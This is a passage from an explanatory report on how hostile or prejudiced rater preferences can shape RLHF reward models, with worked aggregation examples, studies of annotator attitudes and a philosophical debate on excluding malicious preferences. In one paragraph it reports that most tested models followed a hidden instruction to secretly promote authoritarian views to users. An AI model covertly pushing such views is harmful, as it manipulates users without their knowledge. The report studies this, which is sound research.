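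Many raters are crowd workers who do small paid tasks online. Users can be raters too. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes ChatGPT prompting a user to choose the better of two answers, presumably to train a later reward model. Neither group is a cross-section of the public.

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that companies seldom make clear what raters' judgments are for. If raters are meant to apply the company's own standards to cases its staff have no time for, the company can overrule the 40 who chose the disparaging answer about the flats. It would also hire raters who tend to agree with it. OpenAI did roughly this for InstructGPT, a 2022 model, using 75% agreement with its own researchers as a rough cutoff when it chose raters.

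The company could instead treat the choices as evidence. Someone who knows the local housing market can help the company find out whether landlords turn the families away. It needs a representative sample of residents to find out what the town considers offensive, and it should record the percentage who hold each view, not only the majority view.

The last possibility Coyne considers is that raters act as a small legislature with some authority over the company. They would have to be representative, and the company would have to accept decisions it disliked. If they voted 60 to 40 for the disparaging answer, the company would have a reason to produce it, though Coyne thinks the raters' authority could have limits.

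The wording of the question can push raters towards one of these roles. Raters who are asked "Which answer fits company policy better?" are meant to apply the company's standard, but they can use their own if the question is "Which answer do you prefer?" A rule-follower like Harriet might choose the fair answer when asked about policy and the disparaging one when asked what she prefers.

### How many hostile raters it takes

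Suppose 35% of the raters are hostile to the families and choose the disparaging answer with probability 0.95. The other 65% have nothing against the families, but some of them like the livelier writing, and they choose it with probability 0.40. These numbers are illustrative. The share of all choices that go to the disparaging answer is:

0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.5925

The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into choice probabilities. Worked backwards, it turns a choice rate p into a difference between scores, ln(p / (1 − p)). The disparaging answer's choice rate is 0.5925, so it scores ln(0.5925 / 0.4075), or about 0.37, higher than the fair one.

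| Share of hostile raters | Choices for the disparaging answer | Its score minus the fair answer's |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | +0.37 |
| 18% | 50% | 0 |
| 13% | 47% | −0.11 |

The disparaging answer becomes the preferred one when hostile raters make up about 18% of the pool. That small a share is enough because the other raters are almost evenly split, choosing the disparaging answer with probability 0.40. If that probability were 0.20, hostile raters would need to make up 40% of the pool. Instructions that get ordinary raters to look past lively writing could therefore help as much as removing hostile raters.

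The shares of 35% and 13% match PRRI's 2025 figures for Americans whose RWA scores are high or very high, and for those whose scores are very high. But high scorers are not the same group as the example's hostile raters. Many high scorers would not choose the disparaging answer 95% of the time, and some low scorers would. A company's raters are also not a national sample, so the survey can't show whether more or less than 18% of them are hostile.

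Training can turn a narrow majority of raters' choices into an answer the chatbot gives almost every time. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from how it wrote before. In the standard version, training that fully succeeds multiplies the odds of the disparaging answer over the fair one by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. If d is 0.37 and β is 0.1, the odds rise about 40-fold. If the chatbot wrote the two answers equally often before training, it would then write the disparaging one about 98% of the time, even though raters chose the fair one 41% of the time.

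Hiring more raters reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of a bias that many raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about raters under prolonged psychological strain. In its mathematical model, if strain shifts raters' preferences in a consistent direction, the shift remains when their judgments are pooled and affects the reward, even if the raters work independently. The paper proposes ways to test whether this happens in practice.

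Some of the 65% may not have a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up a preference on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

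### What pooling hides

In the example, a third of the raters are hostile. The reward model would learn the same scores if none were hostile but each chose the disparaging answer with probability 0.5925, because the pooled data don't distinguish the two cases.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. They proved that with hidden context, a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of choices it wins against each other answer, averaged over all the other answers.

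With only two answers, the Borda count gives the same result as majority rule, but a third answer can change the winner. Suppose the chatbot also writes an evasive answer saying that housing is a complicated subject. Sixty raters rank the fair answer first, the disparaging one second and the evasive one last. The other 40 rank the disparaging answer first, the evasive one second and the fair one last.

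| Answer | Against the fair answer | Against the disparaging answer | Against the evasive answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Disparaging | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Evasive | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The disparaging answer wins, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer the fair one. If each pair is compared equally often, the disparaging answer's fitted score is about 0.31 higher than the fair one's.

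The 40 might also be lying when they rank the fair answer below the evasive one. If they ranked it honestly, its average would rise to 80% and it would win. By ranking it last, they get the disparaging answer they want. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

Real training only approximates this, because the proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen answers. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, note that each rater sees a tiny sample of an endless range of answers, and that the reward model also has to score answers nobody has compared. They consider strategic voting less pressing in these conditions. It would be hard for one crowd worker to plan, though an organised group of users might manage it.

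Pooling judgments also hides how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority then has slightly less to read, but poorer students miss information they may need to afford college.

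Giving more weight to people who care more would help those students, but it could help hostile raters too. Suppose a company uses each group's score difference to measure how much that group cares. In the example of the flats, the difference is +2.94 for the hostile raters and −0.41 for the others. With 13% hostile raters, the average is about +0.03, so the disparaging answer narrowly wins, although it loses when the company pools the choices. However, the score difference reflects how consistently a group chooses, which isn't the same as how much it cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone, however many, can't always reveal which answer has the higher average value to people.

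They propose training reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, which at least makes disagreement visible. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Ranking answers by a score near the bottom of the predicted range cut this to 13% with one version of the method, which still judged helpfulness nearly as well. For the question about the flats, this ranking would count against the disparaging answer, which some raters would detest. But if the 40 detested the fair answer just as much, the chatbot might give the evasive one.

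### When averaging overrides a minority

Another approach is to fit a separate model to each person and average the models. Researchers proposed this for the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people chose whom a driverless car should hit if it couldn't avoid a crash. Each person's model is a list of weights, for example on saving children or passengers, and the car would use the average weights.

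Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how averaging people's preference weights affects a minority when the members of each group all agree with one another. Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of the disputes, because opposing weights cancel out and most of what remains comes from the majority. The minority's position gets worse the more the groups disagree. Under the paper's formula, a 20% minority wins about 16% of the disputed choices if the groups agree on about half of all choices, but only about 6% if they agree on about one in six.

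Averaging mostly protects the families if the hostile raters are the 20% minority, but it leaves the families with almost no influence if they are the minority and the majority is hostile.

Strategic reporting can make this worse. The majority can exaggerate its weights to cancel out the minority's, and it wins every dispute whenever the two sides settle on fixed reports that neither wants to change. Letting a randomly chosen person decide each case would remove the incentive to lie and give the minority its proportional share of decisions, but a hostile minority would then decide a fifth of the disputes.

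Feffer and colleagues studied simple lists of weights, not the large neural networks that companies use as reward models. But there is some evidence from real choices. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested several rules on Moral Machine data and found that a single combined model tended to match majority opinion.

### Do raters' attitudes reach the labels?

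The best evidence that hostile preferences affect people's judgments comes from people who label offensive posts. Developers use such labels to train systems that detect abuse. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts, five of them prejudiced against Black people. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found those five less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). The link appeared again in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts.

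Part of this comes from overlap between the scale and the posts. The scale measures resentment of racial minorities, and one of the posts complains about not getting government benefits for being white. Anyone who agrees with the complaint is unlikely to call it racist. But the same overlap would affect a company's raters, since people who believe the disparaging answer about the flats are unlikely to rate it lower for being a slur.

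Sap and colleagues used a traditionalism scale that covers obedience and respect for elders, rather than a measure of RWA. Raters who scored higher on it found the prejudiced posts somewhat less racist (−0.24) and posts with swearing more offensive (0.25). A reward model trained on their ratings might favour chatbot replies that express contempt for a minority, as long as the replies are polite.

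Raters' stereotypes can also affect their judgments. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that inexperienced raters applied the label "hate speech" less often to posts about groups they considered less competent. If the same is true of the town's raters, they may be less likely to object to insults about families they already consider idle.

*Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) measured RWA and SDO in 43 people in the United Kingdom who were hired to label posts as sexist or not. As a group, these raters leaned towards social dominance but not authoritarianism, which is another reason not to guess the attitudes of a company's raters from national surveys.

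Raters high in SDO were less likely to call a post sexist than raters with moderate scores, but raters high in RWA were more likely to. For a post that a moderate scorer had an even chance of calling sexist, the estimates imply a chance of about 15% for someone high in SDO and 93% for someone high in RWA. Jiang and colleagues suggest that SDO is associated with open hostility to women, whereas RWA is associated with protective sexism, which might make people quicker to object to insults. If so, a company that removed every rater high in RWA could lose some of the people most likely to reject demeaning answers.

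These estimates are very uncertain, with margins of error that run from 4% to 41% for SDO and from 67% to 99% for RWA. Raters with very high RWA, who should show the strongest effect, did not differ significantly from moderate scorers. The raters also agreed with one another hardly more than by chance. Searches found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured RWA or SDO in raters. Labelling posts as sexist is also a different task from choosing between a chatbot's answers.

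*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that task. The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. They recorded participants' politics and demographics, but not their RWA or SDO. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, but politics made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity.

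The researchers then trained seven models on different people's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings wrote more emotionally aware answers than those trained on conservatives'. So differences between raters can carry over into a model's behaviour, though the effects here were small, at about 3 to 5 percentage points.

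How the researchers handled disagreement among raters made a bigger difference. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.158 when they used only the majority's verdict and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous cases. Part of the gap may come from the amount of data, since throwing out disputed cases leaves less to train on. Using every rating meant including those from hostile raters, but in this study it still reduced toxicity more than majority voting did.

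### Testing finished models

Several researchers have given authoritarianism questionnaires to finished models. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) describes earlier work by Piedrahita and colleagues, who gave models the F-scale and tested their preferences for world leaders and role models. The models generally favoured democratic values. But psychologists replaced the F-scale because of its flaws, and a model's preference for a democratic leader doesn't show how it will advise someone about a protest.

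Einwiller and colleagues tested 17 models from the United States, Europe, China and Russia in four ways. The models answered 15 questionnaires by choosing from fixed options, responded to the questionnaire statements in their own words, chose what to do in short scenarios, and completed 1,000 realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics.

All the models agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements on the questionnaires. In the writing tasks, only about 1% to 8% of responses were authoritarian. Models from authoritarian countries were not consistently worse than the others.

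Across 14 models, the fixed answers did not predict which models would write authoritarian text (correlation 0.01). Responses in the models' own words predicted it better (0.65), but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.91.

The open responses were also hard to grade. Three other AI models acted as judges, and a response counted as authoritarian only if all three agreed. Compared with human labels, they caught 38% of the authoritarian responses and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest. The researchers corrected for these errors with a formula:

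true rate = (flagged rate − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03)

If the judges flagged 10% of a model's responses, the corrected rate would be 20%. The correction is reasonable, but it magnifies small errors in the flagged rate, which is partly why some of the estimates are so imprecise.

A person's RWA score predicts their prejudices because their answers tend to reflect attitudes that also show up elsewhere. Nobody has established that the same is true of a model's answers. On several of the scales, the models' answers to related statements did not correlate with each other the way people's do. The questionnaires are also public, so a model's training data may have included the statements and research about them. If a model agrees that a leader should crush evil, that shows how it responds to the sentence, but not that it wants anyone crushed or that it learned the response from hostile raters.

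To find out which stage of training produced a response, researchers need to compare versions of the same model from different stages. Einwiller and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, whose developers publish intermediate versions. In the realistic tasks, the version without any instruction training wrote little authoritarian text, and the later versions were similar. This gives no sign that instruction training made the model's writing much more authoritarian, although the later versions scored higher on the fixed-choice questionnaires. The comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings.

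Whoever runs a chatbot can have a much larger effect than any of these. When Einwiller and colleagues added a hidden instruction to secretly promote authoritarian views, 15 of the 17 models became more authoritarian, with a very large increase on the writing tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused, and a small YandexGPT model behaved as before. Even if a company chooses its raters carefully, its model could still write propaganda for a customer who asks for it.

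## Should a wish to see others worse off count at all?

When a company pools its raters' choices, a choice made from spite counts as much as any other. The same is true in the simplest form of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of well-being or satisfied preferences. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about whether to make an exception for hostile preferences. Without such an exception, mild dislike can justify ruining somebody, as long as enough people share it.

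### Ten against one

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, uses a simple formula for people who care how someone else is doing:

utility = own well-being + caring factor × the other person's well-being

The caring factor is positive for someone who is glad when the other person does well, zero for someone who doesn't care either way, and negative for someone hostile. Its size measures how much of their own well-being someone would give up to change the other person's by one unit. With a factor of −0.6, a man would give up anything less than 0.6 units of his own well-being to make the other person lose one unit.

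Suppose ten residents of a town each have a well-being of 5 whatever happens, and each has a caring factor of −0.6 towards one outsider, who has no feelings about them. Under policy P the outsider gets a decent flat and his well-being is 5. Under policy Q the town turns him away and his well-being is 0. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Each resident's utility | Outsider's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
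| P, counting everything | 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Q, counting everything | 5 − 0.6 × 0 = 5 | 0 | 50 |
| P, caring factor set to zero | 5 | 5 | 55 |
| Q, caring factor set to zero | 5 | 0 | 50 |

If everything counts, the town should turn him away. If the hostility doesn't count, it should give him the flat.

The general rule is easy to derive. Say that n people are hostile, each with a caring factor of −h, and that a policy costs the outsider L units of well-being. Each hostile person gains h × L, so the total changes by:

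n × h × L − L = (n × h − 1) × L

The hostility outweighs the harm whenever n × h is greater than 1. In the town, n × h is 10 × 0.6 = 6, and two residents would have been enough, since 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

The size of the harm, L, doesn't affect whether the condition holds, because the residents' satisfaction grows in proportion to the outsider's loss. If Q harmed him twice as much, it would win by twice as much. Most people would instead expect a terrible harm to be harder to justify than a small one.

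In other words, the outsider's well-being counts in the total with a weight of 1 plus the sum of everyone's caring factors towards him. In the town, that weight is 1 − 6 = −5, so his misery raises the total. Adding twenty friends with a factor of +0.3 each would bring his weight back to 1.

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) opens a survey of this debate with a similar case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A prejudiced majority dislikes a small minority so much that even knowing it is there upsets them. Adding up the satisfactions could favour removing the minority, though few people would accept that as a justification. The economist Amartya Sen made the point with two people. In one outcome, the government has taken money from a rich man to help a poor one. In the other, it has let the poor man enjoy torturing the rich one. If each man's utility is the same in both,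 anyone who judges only by utilities has to call the outcomes equally good.

### The limits of goodwill

The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, argued in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) that hostile preferences should not count. He generally deferred to people's preferences, because he thought the final test of what is good for someone is what that person wants. He allowed for correcting mistakes, so that only informed preferences count, but he would exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice even if they survived that correction.

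Harsanyi takes general goodwill and human sympathy to be the reason for satisfying other people's preferences. On this view, someone who helps Frank, the resident who wants the immigrant families to stay in the worst flats, does so out of goodwill towards him, and goodwill towards one person can't create a duty to help him hurt another. Frank still belongs to the moral community, but, as Harsanyi puts it, "not with his whole personality". His wish for a warm flat counts as much as anyone's even though his wish for the families to be cold is excluded.

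Harsanyi's argument is persuasive about sadism, but he lists bad motives without giving a test for recognising others. He acknowledges this in a footnote, where he praises the German philosopher Leonard Nelson for distinguishing legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, regrets that Nelson had no clear criterion, and leaves the problem for another occasion.

Excluding hostile preferences is also in tension with Harsanyi's earlier work. In 1953 he defended utilitarianism by asking what self-interested people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. In the town, such a person would have ten chances in eleven of being a hostile resident. Their expected utility would be about 4.5 under Q and 2.3 under P, so they would choose to have the outsider turned away. The philosopher Eric Rakowski has objected that utilitarians who leave out preferences about other people give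 up their theory's motivating idea. Chang accepts the objection if this kind of choice is the motivating idea, but proposes starting instead from an observer who has equal concern for everybody. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for excluding hostile preferences depend on a commitment to equal concern, which a self-interested person needn't share.

### Double counting

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a more general test, which counts people's personal preferences but not their external ones. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an external preference is about what other people get. In his example, a white applicant to a law school that excludes Black students might favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises Black people, which is an external one.

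He argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Utilitarianism is attractive, in his view, because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. But if external preferences count, a person's chance of getting what he wants also depends on how much others like or respect him. The outsider in the town loses the flat only because of what the residents think of him. He isn't competing with them for anything, since their own well-being is 5 either way.

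Affection distorts the total too. If four relatives each have a caring factor of 0.5 towards a child, her well-being counts three times as much as an orphan's. Dworkin would therefore leave out kind external preferences as well as cruel ones.

H.L.A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that ignoring external preferences is undercounting. It leaves out part of what the people who hold them want, so it is hard to see how the method treats those people equally. Chang largely agrees, arguing that counting these preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he had meant "double counting" only as a summary of his argument.

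Ronald Dworkin imagined a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences should count equally, so they think the Nazi is wrong about how to weigh preferences, which is the question their method is meant to answer. A utilitarian official who adds the Nazi's wish to the total therefore helps carry out a theory that utilitarians must consider false.

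Chang points out that this is awkward but not contradictory. A utilitarian can think a theory false, argue against it, and still count the satisfaction of people who believe it. But the official then has to find out how many people believe the theory, and whether a minority keeps its homes may depend on how popular a bad theory is at the time.

Dworkin's argument also excludes the wrong preferences. It rules out those of people who follow John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice, because that theory competes with utilitarianism too. Yet it doesn't rule out those of a man who has no theory and simply enjoys seeing people like himself get ahead. Chang proposes that an observer with equal concern for everyone would ignore any preference that rests on unequal concern, whether that concern comes from a theory or a taste. Hart could still object that Frank has been counted for less than he wants.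 But Frank can't easily complain of unequal treatment, because nobody else's ill will counts either.

### Laundering and respect

Robert Goodin defends this kind of exclusion in *Laundering preferences* (1995), a chapter of his book *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*. He distinguishes input filters, which keep some preferences out of the calculation, from output filters, such as constitutional rights, which block some results whatever people prefer. This report calls output filters "output limits".

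Goodin tries to justify the input filter as far as possible from people's own preferences. He gives five grounds:

- **Mistaken choices.** A rater may choose the disparaging answer about the flats without knowing that landlords turn the families away.
- **Mutual forbearance.** Frank might give up his say over how others live if they give up theirs over him.
- **Preferences about preferences.** Some people are ashamed of their own prejudice and would be glad if nobody acted on it.
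- **Implied preferences.** A bully enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's dignity. Goodin concludes that the bully's own wish implies that public policy should respect that dignity.
- **The purpose of adding preferences up.** This is Harsanyi's argument that sympathy is the reason for counting preferences at all.

The first four grounds do little to justify excluding Frank's wish. He may know the facts and be content with his attitude. If he belongs to a secure majority, he has little to gain from a bargain, and Goodin admits that such a majority may never need a persistent minority's forbearance. The argument about the bully shows only that the bully needs other people to see his victim as a person, and he can want that and still want his own way. So in Frank's case the filter depends on Harsanyi's argument, or on something like Chang's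 equal concern.

Goodin's more original point is that the state shows disrespect by counting a degrading preference at all, even if rights then prevent the degrading result. Suppose the town council weighs the residents' disgust against the outsider's need, finds that his need is slightly greater, and gives him the flat. Or suppose a constitutional right stops the council from turning him away. He has somewhere to live in both cases, but the officials have still treated other people's contempt as a reason to make him homeless, which Goodin considers an insult in itself.

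As a practical step, Goodin suggests that legislatures extend their rules of courtesy to protect groups of citizens. The British and American legislatures already restrict insults to members during debates. Members could still vote for a racist law for racist reasons, as long as they didn't state those reasons in the chamber. He concedes this would be little more than a polite fiction, but thinks it would be worth having because dignity depends so much on symbols. That argument is weaker for a reward model, since the people it affects can't normally see what went into it, though they could still reasonably object if they found out.

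People also launder their own preferences to some extent when they decide things together. Goodin cites anthropologists who watched Thai villagers discuss public works. As the meetings went on, the villagers gave more weight to the good of the community than they had said they would. Raters usually judge answers alone, so they don't have to defend a spiteful choice to their neighbours. Even a meeting might not stop someone who sincerely thinks the families deserve to suffer, because he can present his hostility as a principle.

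### Counting everything and hoping it is outweighed

Some utilitarians reject all these filters. J.J.C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's. He thought we find sadists repugnant because in the real world they always do harm, which a utilitarian already counts.

R.M. Hare makes the fullest case for this view in his chapter of the Sen and Williams collection. He accepts that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh all the Jews' suffering, it ought to be satisfied, but he thinks it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong. He argues that it will practically never be right to satisfy a sadist's desire either, because the victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, sadists can often find substitute pleasures or even be cured, and letting them have their way has enormous side effects.

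Hare also explains why the conclusion sounds monstrous. Good parents teach children firm principles, such as never helping anyone to hurt people for fun. They choose principles that are simple enough to use under stress and that suit situations that actually occur. People who have absorbed these principles will feel revolted by an imaginary case in which breaking one does more good. According to Hare, their revulsion shows that they were well brought up, not that the utilitarian answer to the imaginary case is wrong.

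Harsanyi and Chang both object that the number of hostile people matters as well as the strength of their desires. No one in the town hates the outsider more than the outsider wants the flat, but there are ten townspeople. If ten million people dislike one man, a caring factor of just over one ten-millionth each is enough to outweigh what he wants.

A defender of Hare can say that this overstates the power of hostility. Few of the ten million will know how the man is doing, and some other people will wish him well. Hostility towards a group may also depend on how its members are doing on average. In that case, n people's hostility outweighs the harm to m victims only if n × h is greater than m. With a factor of −0.001, there would have to be more than a thousand hostile people for every victim. This protects large minorities fairly well but very small ones hardly at all, which is the danger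 Williams had in mind.

Discounting hostile preferences without excluding them doesn't solve the problem. If the town's council multiplied every hostile factor by a tenth, n × h would fall from 6 to 0.6 and the outsider would keep his flat. But with 17 residents, n × h would be 1.02 and he would lose the flat.

Chang also replies that Hare hasn't shown that our intuitions are wrong in this case, only that they might be wrong in strange ones. People who think carefully and at leisure may still conclude that the residents' pleasure shouldn't count. Chang adds that the cases needn't be strange. Racial segregation, immigration limits and laws against gay people all have supporters who would be pleased by them, and when the other arguments are evenly balanced, counting that pleasure could decide the policy.

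The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell add that a policy people dislike may change their preferences, so that refusing to satisfy their current ones raises welfare in the long run. That may sometimes be true, but attitudes such as right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) are very stable. The argument also makes the wrongness of persecution depend on whether the persecutors would eventually stop wanting to persecute.

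### When everyone agrees

Kaplow and Shavell have a stronger objection, based on the Pareto principle, which in its weak form holds that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. They argue that anyone who gives weight to something besides people's utilities, such as fairness or the source of a preference, must sometimes favour making everyone worse off.

The objection applies only when everyone involved wants the outcome that the filter rejects, so it doesn't apply to the town, where the outsider doesn't want to be turned away. *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare* (Vallentyne, 1991) gives two examples. In the first, Robert is choosing music for himself and Maria. He likes disco and opera equally, she likes only disco, and he enjoys making her listen to music she dislikes. In the second, Maria also has a meddlesome wish for Robert to listen to opera, strong enough to make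 up for having to hear it herself. "Filtered" welfare leaves out his malice and her meddling.

| | Robert | Maria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco, filtered (both examples) | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Opera, filtered (both examples) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Disco, everything counted (both examples) | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Opera, everything counted (first example) | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Opera, everything counted (second example) | 120 | 70 | 190 |

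In the first example, counting everything makes opera as good as disco, but only because Robert enjoys Maria's discomfort. Vallentyne thinks opera should lose. In the second, the filter still selects disco, even though both would be happier with opera. Here Vallentyne thinks opera should win, since nobody suffers for it.

He therefore proposes a rule between counting suspect welfare in full and ignoring it. The rule starts with the options that would be acceptable on the filtered figures. It rejects any option that would leave somebody with less welfare, counting everything, than they would have under any of those options. If the option with the highest full total is still available, the rule selects it. In the first example the rule rejects opera, because Maria would get 0 instead of 60. In the second it selects opera. In the town it rejects Q, because the outsider would get 0 instead of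 5. Vallentyne calls the proposal exploratory and assumes, without much argument, that suspect welfare should sometimes count.

Chang reaches a similar compromise, arguing that a theory of fairness can contain several principles and give the Pareto principle priority over the others. The filter then matters only when preferences conflict and somebody wants its protection. This answers Kaplow and Shavell's charge that fairness must sometimes make everyone worse off.

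But the compromise is hard to accept in some cases. Suppose two neighbours each have a well-being of 5 and a caring factor of −1.5 towards the other. Each has a utility of 5 − 7.5 = −2.5. If a feud ruined both, each would have a well-being and a utility of 0, so both prefer ruin. Under Vallentyne's rule and Chang's compromise, an official who could ruin them both should do so. Harsanyi's argument implies the opposite, since goodwill towards either neighbour is no reason to ruin the other.

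This is more convincing in some cases than in others. Most people would let two boxers hit each other if both wanted to fight, but far fewer would want a council to burn down two houses because each owner hated the other more than he loved his home. Chang assumes the Pareto principle for the sake of argument without defending it as a universal rule, and the homeowners' feud suggests a reason to doubt that it is one.

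### Losing altruism too

The most obvious drawback of Dworkin's test is that it excludes kind wishes as well as cruel ones. If a woman wants her neighbour to get a better flat, the test excludes her wish because it is about what someone else gets. Harsanyi at first counted such wishes, though Chang reports that he later came to agree with Dworkin.

Dworkin would also leave out some preferences about a person's own life if they depend on a view about others, such as an ascetic's preference to consume little so that others can have more. Kaplow and Shavell compare two opera singers, one who performs for the money and one who performs only because she also loves to please an audience. Suppose the effort of singing lowers the second singer's well-being by 5, while her pay adds 3 and her enjoyment of pleasing the audience adds 4, so she gains 2 overall. A planner who ignored that enjoyment would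 think that she lost 2 and would have a reason to discourage her from singing. By the same reasoning, the planner should try to persuade environmentalists not to recycle.

Chang avoids this by looking at what a preference is about instead of where it comes from. The singer's preference is about how she spends her own evening, so it counts, whatever inspired it. If a man finds pornography immoral and doesn't want to see it in the street, that preference also counts because it is about his own experience, but his wish that nobody should look at it at home doesn't count.

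This solves the problem for the singer but not for the woman who wants her neighbour to have a better flat. *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (Sobel, 1998) argues that counting all such preferences and excluding some of them both cause problems. If every preference counts as part of a person's own well-being, unselfish people lose out, because their share of the weight goes to helping others while selfish people's goes to themselves. If some preferences don't count, the total no longer reflects what people care about, since someone might rather save 10,000 acres of rainforest than get a promotion.

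Sobel suggests letting well-informed people decide where to put their share of the weight, as long as they understand how it will be combined with everyone else's. This would let the rainforest's supporter give up her promotion. As it stands, it would also let Frank put his whole share towards keeping the families in the worst flats. Any weight he used this way would not go towards his own interests, but the principle doesn't exclude his hostility.

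A narrower filter might still count kind wishes for others. C. Edwin Baker, a legal scholar whom Chang discusses, would exclude an external preference only if it denies that people have equal worth. Rakowski considered and rejected such a filter because other external preferences also cause trouble. In an example from the legal scholar Larry Alexander, someone can believe that women should do certain jobs and men others without thinking either sex is worth less, but that doesn't help a woman who wants one of the men's jobs.

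### Sorting the questionnaire statements

The filters can be tested on the statements psychologists use to measure RWA and SDO. Agreeing with a statement isn't always the same as wanting something, so the table describes a wish that could lie behind each statement.

| Wish | Statement, paraphrased | Harsanyi: exclude ill will | Dworkin and Chang: exclude external preferences | Baker: exclude denials of equal worth |
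|---|---|---|---|---|
| To live traditionally | Old-fashioned values still show the best way to live (RWA) | Counts | Counts for Chang; Dworkin might exclude it if it depends on a view about others | Counts |
| To make others live traditionally | The country will be great if people honour their forefathers and obey the authorities (RWA) | Counts if well meant, unless it is purely a moral view | Excluded | Usually counts |
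| To see people punished | Troublemakers should feel that society doesn't want them (RWA) | Depends on the motive | Excluded, apart from a wish for one's own safety | Depends on the reason |
| To keep groups ranked | Certain groups have to be kept in their place (SDO) | Unclear without malice | Excluded, apart from a wish for one's own advantage | Excluded |

There is little dispute that the wish to live traditionally should count. The retired postman may want to go to church, defer to his elders and keep his house as his parents did. None of the three filters excludes that preference unless he holds it for the sake of some theory about other people. This is one reason not to ignore everything a person wants because of a high RWA score.

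The filters give different results when someone wants others to live as they do. Harriet, the resident who worries about order, might want the immigrant families to join the local church because she thinks it would do them good. She bears them no ill will and may think them her equals, so her wish passes Baker's test and Harsanyi's test for malice. Harsanyi might still exclude it if it is a moral conviction, because he counts only personal preferences, which for him include kindness towards others. Dworkin and Chang would exclude it either way, because it is about how the families live.

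Punishment is an even harder case. If Harriet wants a burglar in prison so that her house is safe, her preference is personal and everyone would count it. If she wants him to suffer because he deserves it, Dworkin and Chang would exclude the wish. Harsanyi's list includes resentment, but he doesn't explain how to tell resentment from a sense of justice. The result of Baker's test might depend on whether she would want the same sentence for her own son. This disagreement matters in practice because the wish is so common, as the 2016 German survey found.

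Harsanyi's test doesn't clearly exclude the wish for rank, even though that wish looks like the easiest to exclude. Suppose Frank would be content for the families to prosper as long as he stayed well ahead. His utility might be his own well-being plus 0.6 times the gap between him and them. This equals 1.6 times his own well-being minus 0.6 times theirs, so his caring factor is negative even though he feels no malice. Setting the factor to zero removes his wish for rank along with other people's spite. Baker's test excludes the wish if Frank thinks the families are worth less than he is, but it would allow a man's wish to see his brother fail if he regards his brother as an equal.

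Dworkin's and Chang's filter also excludes the wish that no group should dominate another, because that too is a preference about what other people get. In the example of the flats, 60 of the 100 raters preferred the fair answer. If some of them did so for the families' sake, the company would have to ignore that preference along with the hostility of some of the 40. It would be left with the raters' preferences about their own reading, and several raters found the disparaging answer livelier. The families' wish not to be insulted is a personal preference and would count in full, but the company would have to ask the families.

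## Would better information or reflection remove hostile preferences?

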